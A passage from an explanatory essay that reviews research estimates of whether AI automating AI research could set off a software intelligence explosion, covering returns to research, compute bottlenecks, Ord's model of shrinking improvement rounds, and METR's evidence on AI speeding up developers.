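| Change in the growth rate with each doubling | +15% | None | −16% |
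| Time for the first ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 23 months | 3.3 years | 8 years |
| Time for the next ten doublings | 6 months | 3.3 years | 46 years |

Taken literally, the equation makes efficiency infinite after 31 months in the first case. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, since some limit would stop the growth first, but that limit could be very far above today's level. Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. For example, if *A* rises at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, it eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite on every future date. Ruling out a mathematical singularity therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

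Ord also argues that this equation describes a growing number of AI researchers who are each as good as before, which isn't really an explosion of intelligence. That growth would lead first to a collective superintelligence rather than a smarter individual system. He thinks the equation may still give a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Estimates of *r*

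λ and β are hard to measure separately, but in a field that has improved at a steady rate, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every eighteen months, *r* is 1.5.

The best data come from chess. Developers of Stockfish, a chess program, record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts the improvements into equivalent savings in computing time and measures effort by the number of tests. It estimates an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1.

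Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. Its median estimates of *r* were above 1 in all four fields, but none of the differences from 1 was statistically significant, and each estimate relied on a single average rate of progress. For the whole US economy, estimates of *r* are only about 0.25 to 0.32. Software research seems to have unusually high returns, which is one reason to take seriously the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms alone, without more chips.

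In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that it could. They found that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which would put *r* above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range for *r* as 1 to 4.

Other estimates are similar but no more certain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* at 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate their tenfold speed-up. But Ho and Whitfill think the data are too weak and the models too crude to settle the question without experiments.

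### How large an explosion would be

An *r* above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it doesn't tell us how far AI would get before slowing down. Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. Research labour grows 900-fold, while the company's computing power stays the same. The result depends mainly on three quantities:

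- **The initial speed-up.** They estimate that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. This is far less than 900 because researchers duplicate effort and still need computing power for experiments.
- **The value of *r* after that.** Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limit.** They think software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it could improve no further.

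Their median for *r* starts from an estimate for computer vision, which they then adjust five times:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms make AI more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
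| Returns to research get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The last figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. A moderate error in any one of them could move *r* across the threshold.

The distance to the limit is even more of a guess. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain uses about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning, so matching human learning would make training more efficient by about four factors of ten. They add another four to ten factors of ten for ways in which AI could learn better than people do. For example, a person spends only part of each day studying things relevant to their job.

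In their model, *r* falls steadily as software approaches the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings. Progress then slows, although it may still be much faster than before automation.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance at about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and at about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. These figures refer to total progress, and about half of that has recently come from extra computing power, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual gains to produce three years of total progress. They also roughly estimate a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median forecast in AI 2027.

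Much of this speed comes from the initial jump, which doesn't require *r* to be above 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by how much research it can do, has recently doubled every three months. If automation initially makes that eight times faster but *r* is only 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, using their central value for duplicated effort. But the first doubling takes only eleven days, and software still doubles about twelve times in the first year. So even a loop that is fizzling out could produce three years of software progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

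If *r* is below 1, acceleration cannot sustain itself on fixed hardware, and a very large gain in capability is less likely. A fast takeoff would still be possible, because a short burst might be enough to reach superintelligence if human-level AI is only a few years of progress away from it.

All these results depend on rough inputs. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that part of the estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* came from guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that readers would mistake the model's formality for evidence. Davidson and Houlden largely agree, calling the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warning of "garbage in, garbage out". Their percentages are best read as a careful summary of their own judgement.

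### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, objects that the usual model allows enough weak researchers to replace any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

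If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, even unlimited AI labour would make research only about six times as productive if half the tasks were automated. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips over all of them.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by comparing two growth rates. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, and the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

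Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli also estimates how research work is divided between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli then removes the part of this progress that came from larger training runs and estimates a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

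An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli says the data are too noisy to treat 49% as the probability of an explosion. The simulations still show that the published evidence fits either outcome about equally well.

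The rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

In the model, a government could prevent a software explosion by limiting efficiency gains, however quickly capability improved. At the central estimate, it would need to lower the returns on efficiency by only about 6%, but if the true value were near the top of the range, the limit would have to be far stricter.

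The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it may make an explosion look too easy. It could also make one look too hard, because it treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only more efficient. It also assumes that some tasks always need people, so it doesn't show what would happen if companies automated every task.

### How strong the loop has been so far

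Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would already keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their test uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. It multiplies three of them:

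strength of the loop = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability

Progress accelerates on its own if the result is above 1. The first term is the *r* of the earlier models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.

For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

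They have almost no data for the second term, so they work out how large it would have to be. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. At that rate, 4.5 points would nearly double research output, which is roughly what it takes to double efficiency again.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies at the start of this period didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. To average 15% per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

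On these figures, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself, several times Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2. Even 0.6 may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers were probably exaggerated. Research also requires more than human labour, so making people four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. The average is therefore weak evidence about the newest models. Chan and colleagues think the same evidence suggests that the gains haven't reached the threshold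 but are probably approaching it.

Some evidence also suggests that AIs doing research run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR tested how well agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and spending more on human labour brought better returns. If that is typical, doubling the number of AI researchers adds much less than doubling the number of human researchers, and the step L = C × A overestimates L.

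A company with better AI earns more money and can buy more chips and data, which improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that these effects add to the software loop, so AI progress could accelerate even if better algorithms alone weren't enough. The acceleration would probably be slower, because the company has to earn the money before spending it.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

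For self-improvement to accelerate, AI only has to get better at the skills that produce better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills "narrow capabilities" and call those that matter to the rest of the economy "broad capabilities". An AI might become extremely good at making training runs cheaper without getting much better at negotiating contracts or managing a hospital.

Self-improvement could fizzle out because a computer can often check whether an algorithm is faster, while other skills may need data that is slow or expensive to collect. As algorithms improve, each further gain might help less with the skills that lack data.

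Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow 15% faster but reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 19%. Broad capabilities then grow about 7% more slowly after each doubling, even though AI gets better at AI research at an accelerating rate.

The acceleration in algorithms could also be temporary, because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. If AI learns to improve only one of two equally expensive steps in a training run, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program already uses chips at 50% efficiency, using them better can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to help with the remaining steps.

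Acceleration in only a few areas could make AI systems' skills even more uneven than they are today. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman at cyber operations and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. Such a system could do a great deal of harm without being the superintelligence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind.

The distinction may not last, because an AI that is good only at algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from much less data or to keep learning while they work. Broad capabilities could then catch up quickly.

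### Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates are all fairly close to the threshold of 1, but they measure different things.

| Source | What the estimate describes | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | People improving a chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | People improving language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI doing all AI research | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
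| Tadepalli | AI doing a growing share of research, but never all of it | 1.07 for efficiency; 3.45 for capability | 0.45–2.52; 0.60–8.22 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI helping people with research in 2025 and 2026 | About 0.6 | None given |

One cause of disagreement is how to count research effort. Tadepalli uses the number of staff at the leading companies, which has more than doubled each year. The number of research and engineering staff across the AI sector has grown by only about 23% a year. Dividing the same rate of efficiency progress by that slower growth would give returns of more than 4 instead of 1.07. The leading companies are probably the better guide because they develop the most advanced systems, but counting only their staff leaves out the outside researchers whose ideas they also use.

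Another is how to count progress. Davidson and Houlden treat an increase in capability as equivalent to having more copies of the AI, which doubles their estimate of *r*. When they count only reductions in the compute needed to run the AI, their estimate is between 1 and 2, before allowing for fixed hardware or worsening returns. Tadepalli keeps capability separate from efficiency, so a large gain in capability can't make up for slow progress in efficiency.

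The most serious disagreement is about how much progress in algorithms depends on growth in computing power. Tadepalli uses a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, but almost all of it came from changes that help more in larger training runs. The gain that didn't depend on scale was only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9% a year. Tadepalli also uses an estimate of more than threefold a year, based on the falling cost of running models. If the lower figure is the right guide to progress on fixed hardware, a software explosion is very unlikely.

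Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If they had been limited to the same chips for a decade, they might have found algorithms that got more out of small runs. AIs doing this research with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for such algorithms, but nobody knows how much improvement they would find.

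Some of the apparent conflict arises because the sources describe different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues describe a period when people still led most of the research, while Davidson and Houlden describe what happens after AI has replaced them. The loop could easily be too weak to sustain itself in the first stage but strong enough in the second, because people would no longer slow down the rest of the work. A low estimate for today's loop is therefore good evidence that an explosion had not begun when the data were collected, but weak evidence about what would happen after full automation.

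## Chips, experiments and the time each round takes

Once AI does all the research, people no longer slow it down, but a shortage of chips might. AI researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it, which takes computing power. A laboratory with enough chips for a hundred experiments a week can't run more than that, even with a million automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

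A million good researchers would waste fewer experiments than a thousand would. But once they had made every experiment as informative as possible, progress couldn't speed up without more chips. It would then slow down, because ideas get harder to find and each discovery would need more experiments than the last. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he doesn't find it decisive.

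### When a shortage of chips caps progress

Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is the pace of progress in algorithms, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on computing power. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to chips, a firm that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. A 10% rise in relative wages therefore leads to about 20% more computing power per researcher if σ is 2, and about 5% more if σ is 0.5.

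Suppose chips and labour matter equally today, so α is 0.5, and the supply of chips stays fixed while AI adds labour. The table gives the pace of progress compared with today's.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8× | 2.8× | 4.3× |
| 100 times | 1.98× | 6× | 30× |
| 1,000 times | 2× | 10× | 266× |
| 1 million times | 2× | 24× | 250,000× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 32× | Unlimited |

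When σ is below 1, no amount of labour can push progress past a certain speed, however clever or fast the researchers are. There is no such limit when σ is 1 or higher, but at exactly 1 extra labour helps less than it does above 1, and a thousand times as much labour makes progress about 32 times as fast.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions for an explosion on fixed chips in each case. If σ is above 1, the returns to research (*r*) need only exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research spending must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which would cut their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers could then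 set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If the companies responded by buying so much more that its share of their spending rose, computing power and labour are good substitutes.

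When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power directly, that is what they found. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, well above the threshold.

They then counted near-frontier experiments instead, meaning experiments about as large as a company's biggest training runs. Those runs had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

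There are good reasons to count experiments by size. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Whitfill and Wu also point out that taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if computing power alone were the right measure.

But the data for near-frontier experiments are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. An error of the same factor every year would matter little, but they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time. The higher estimate isn't secure either, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below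 the threshold, when they calculated chip prices another way.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. That seems right, since the results depend on which of two models is used, and the data can't show which is correct.

### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson was answering researchers at Epoch AI, who had taken an estimate of about 0.7 for σ from American manufacturing. That estimate implies that even unlimited AI labour could make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as they do today. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings from about two to 100 times today's pace.

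Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. Most come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1, and 46% if it is 2. These percentages are close enough that small measurement errors could determine whether the estimate implies a low ceiling or none.

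The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. If that is roughly right, a sixfold ceiling on what unlimited superhuman researchers could achieve looks too low.

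Davidson also argues that a laboratory can run more experiments without more chips. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can test twice as many such models on the same chips. This works less well for near-frontier experiments, because a laboratory would normally use the same savings to make its largest model more capable. It could instead hold its largest model's ability steady for a while and run tests at that level with less and less computing power.

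Firms also get better at using a plentiful input over time. A factory that suddenly had ten times as many workers would at first have nothing for most of them to do, but it could eventually redesign the work around them. Davidson thinks AGIs might reorganise research in days or weeks. They could study small experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, or look for improvements that need few experiments, and success with any one of these would be enough for an explosion.

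The history of AI supports him up to a point. Between 2012 and 2025, computing power for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while human research labour grew by only three or four. If σ were far below 1, companies with so many more chips per researcher would have little use for additional chips. If companies had spent equally on chips and researchers in 2012, chips would now take about 0.003% of research spending with a σ of 0.5, and about 11% with a σ of 0.83. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the actual share is about two-thirds.

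That is strong evidence against a low σ for computing power as such, but weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because the largest training runs grew along with the supply of chips. Davidson replies that the world can run significantly fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, so progress in algorithms should have slowed if it depended on them. This counts against a σ near zero. But if σ were only moderately below 1, growth in the number of researchers could have made up for the loss so far, though it might not do so indefinitely.

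Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. He therefore expects chips to hold back an explosion mainly in its late stages. The table suggests that chips would matter sooner, because a thousand times today's labour would make progress only ten times as fast at the bottom of his range and 32 times as fast at the top. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

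### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill call for experiments on AI research itself. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover. It could also check how often an algorithm that works in small training runs also works in large ones. If it usually does, researchers can rely on small runs. But only a few companies can afford to check this at the largest scale.

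Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour on a project instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The survey would be easy to run but hard to interpret, because managers would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 41% gain.

Some evidence suggests that today's AI research agents are limited more by their skill than by a shortage of chips. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which the research agent Codex repeated its projects on much more powerful chips. Its results did not consistently improve, and its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was held back by its skill at designing experiments. An AGI would by definition not have this weakness,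 so chips could become the main constraint just as AI becomes good at research.

The design of *TasteVal* (2026) could help show how far good judgement can replace computing power. An AI chooses which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries them out. The AI has one chip, 40 hours of computing time and 120 hours in total, and the test compares it with human experts. If better AIs keep getting much better results from the same 40 hours, a fixed supply of chips is less of an obstacle than it seems.

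### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Chips may also limit progress by restricting the size of the final training run, even if experiments need little computing power. Anson Ho of Epoch AI illustrates this with the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000.

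So a single invention can keep producing gains for years, as long as training runs keep growing. Much of the yearly improvement can come from using an old discovery on a larger scale, so steady improvement doesn't show that researchers are making a steady stream of discoveries. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that part of the improvement would stop too.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality beyond the level of training compute adds nothing. If training compute is fixed at 100 units, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 makes capability ten times as high, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. Beyond that limit, a million AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms without making their company's AI more capable.

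The evidence for this is thin. The training runs in the study never went above 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure of 20,000 relies on extending a trend over at least five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks better data explain much of the progress in software, and those gains may depend less on scale. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities but took only 3% of the computing power to train. But this reduced the computing power needed for an existing ability, and the larger model had to exist first.

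Ho estimates that software progress is about tenfold a year, well above the threefold that some earlier studies used. By itself, this would make an explosion more likely, but he thinks the dependence on scale outweighs it, and gives about a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year. That is within Davidson's range for almost the same event, so they disagree more about which bottleneck matters than about the forecast. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and including them would make an explosion less common in the simulations.

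### Why the rounds have to get shorter

Even unlimited chips would not make progress instantaneous. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The Jones equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, which is why it allows efficiency to become infinite on a fixed date.

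Ord instead treats improvement as a series of rounds, in which one system helps to build a better one and the better one then starts work. Each round has a gain and a generation time, which is how long the round takes. He proves that capability passes every finite level before some fixed date if and only if two things are true:

- The lengths of all the rounds, although there are infinitely many of them, add up to a finite time.
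- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If the first takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

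Whether capability becomes infinite by a given date depends surprisingly little on the size of the gains. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies capability *A* by 2 to the power of *A*, but the rounds shorten too slowly, so capability stays finite on every date. In another, the gains get smaller every round, yet capability still becomes infinite because the rounds shorten slightly faster. Any finite number of rounds produces only a finite gain, so capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then.

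Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years when the AI takes over. The AI runs on the new computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. As in Chalmers's example of ever faster machines, the total time is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

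On paper, computers become infinitely fast after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because somebody has to make and install the new chips. This minimum makes no difference for the first 3.75 years, when four doublings make computers 16 times as fast. But in the next three months, computers double in speed only once instead of infinitely many times. After that they double four times a year, so they become 16 times as fast each year. After five years, they are 512 times as fast as at the start.

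The minimum time per round rules out infinite speed, but growth is still very rapid, with eight times as many doublings a year as before the AI took over. Growth can keep accelerating if the gains from each round get larger. Ord considers it very unlikely that the time per round can shrink to zero, so he expects that any growth faster than exponential would not reach infinity in a finite time.

His theorem also limits what people can learn from estimates of *r*. Whether growth runs to infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of capability, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. An *r* above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but how quickly the rounds are getting shorter and how short they could become also matter. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the main stage of training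 on large amounts of data) and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could improve itself through several loops, some of which take much longer per round than others. Ord gives seconds for improving a scaffold (the ordinary software through which a model uses tools and organises its work), months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on today's best chips. Chip design falls somewhere in between.

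| Loop | What AI improves | Typical length of a round | What is hard to speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Scaffolds, algorithms and training data | Seconds for a scaffold; months for pretraining | Experiments and training runs |
| Chip design | Better chips from existing factories | A year or more | Making and testing the first chips |
| Chip production | New machines and manufacturing processes | Years; decades for a successor to EUV | Building and adjusting physical equipment |

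An AI could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times in a day, but the model inside would stay the same, and Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly. Pretraining can change the model itself, so the time each round of pretraining takes is probably a better guide to the speed of a software explosion.

If pretraining takes four months and algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in two months or a better one in four. Competition may push companies towards the better model, which would keep the rounds long. Some efficiency gains are also small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. At 1% a round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

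The chip loops are too slow to drive a rise that takes only months. If a chip takes two years to design and produce, and an AI halves the design time but can't speed up the factory, the whole round still takes more than a year. Over several years these loops could matter a great deal, because better chips raise the limit on software progress. In the constant-elasticity formula, that limit rises in proportion to *K*.

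Companies keep buying more chips even without new designs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's supply for experiments grew that quickly, a ceiling of ten times today's pace would rise to 33 times within a year. It would rise much less if only near-frontier experiments counted and the largest training runs grew just as fast. Assuming a fixed supply of chips is therefore reasonable for an explosion lasting a few months but too pessimistic about the pace of one lasting several years.

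### Where an explosion would stop

AI faces limits on how capable it can become, as well as on how fast it can progress. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, could not predict the weather a year ahead, and would lose a chess game it started with only a king. Such limits are probably far above the human level, but Ord lists others that AI might reach much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible algorithm. Training data also contain little about skills that people rarely put into words. The first AI in the series might also have some weakness that it can't correct in its successors.

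An intelligence explosion might therefore not end close to perfect intelligence, though some people assume it would. The level it reaches could also depend on the kind of AI it starts from.

METR's time horizon, a measure of AI ability, would be infinite if an AI never made a mistake on the kinds of task in the test, however long the task. The AI might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas. A sharp rise in the time horizon would be a reason for concern, but it wouldn't show that an AI had become superintelligent.

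Ord thinks growth might go through several phases. At first, AI would shorten the rounds, so progress would speed up. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would continue at a steady but very high rate, then level off as AI approached some limit on its capability. People who expect an explosion and people who expect growth to slow down would then both be right, but about different phases.

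How much such an explosion matters depends on how far AI advances before progress levels off. Ord points out that if recursive self-improvement made progress only ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. That would be enough to create many of the dangers he associates with speed.

A takeoff could be fast even if a shortage of chips for experiments limited it from the start. Suppose the shortage kept algorithms from ever improving more than ten times as fast as they do today. About half of recent AI progress came from better algorithms, so if computing power kept growing as usual, AI as a whole would advance about 5.5 times as fast as it does now. Six months at that pace would bring nearly three years' worth of progress, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the gap between the first AGI and ASI were that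 small, the takeoff would take about six months.

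## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI has begun to drive its own improvement, progress should be speeding up by more than growth in chips and staff can explain. By late 2026 there was evidence that this was happening at Anthropic. Much of the evidence is indirect, and researchers disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI and whether it will continue.

### Trials with software developers

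The best early experiment found that AI slowed software developers down. In 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, according to the summary in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

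METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer AI, but the method no longer worked. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They may well have been the developers AI helped most, so their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

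Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. METR (2026) asked people both how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. The answers can differ, because someone who finishes twice as many tasks with AI may be adding tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR considers surveys useful alongside other evidence but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The developers in the 2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

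### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures what AI can do, not how much it helps researchers. At the usual 50% success rate, the time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Growth has also sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its set of tasks, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that annual growth had risen from about threefold before 2024 to about tenfold, or one doubling every 110 days.

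This doesn't show that AI caused the change. Developers were also spending much more on reinforcement learning, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing costs.

The measure is also reaching its limits, because METR has too few tasks longer than about 16 hours to make reliable estimates above that length. The 50% standard is also generous. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of only about an hour when it had to succeed 80% of the time. Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) think there may be no finite time horizon that would be enough. They now prefer to forecast automated coding from estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

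### Anthropic's productivity figures

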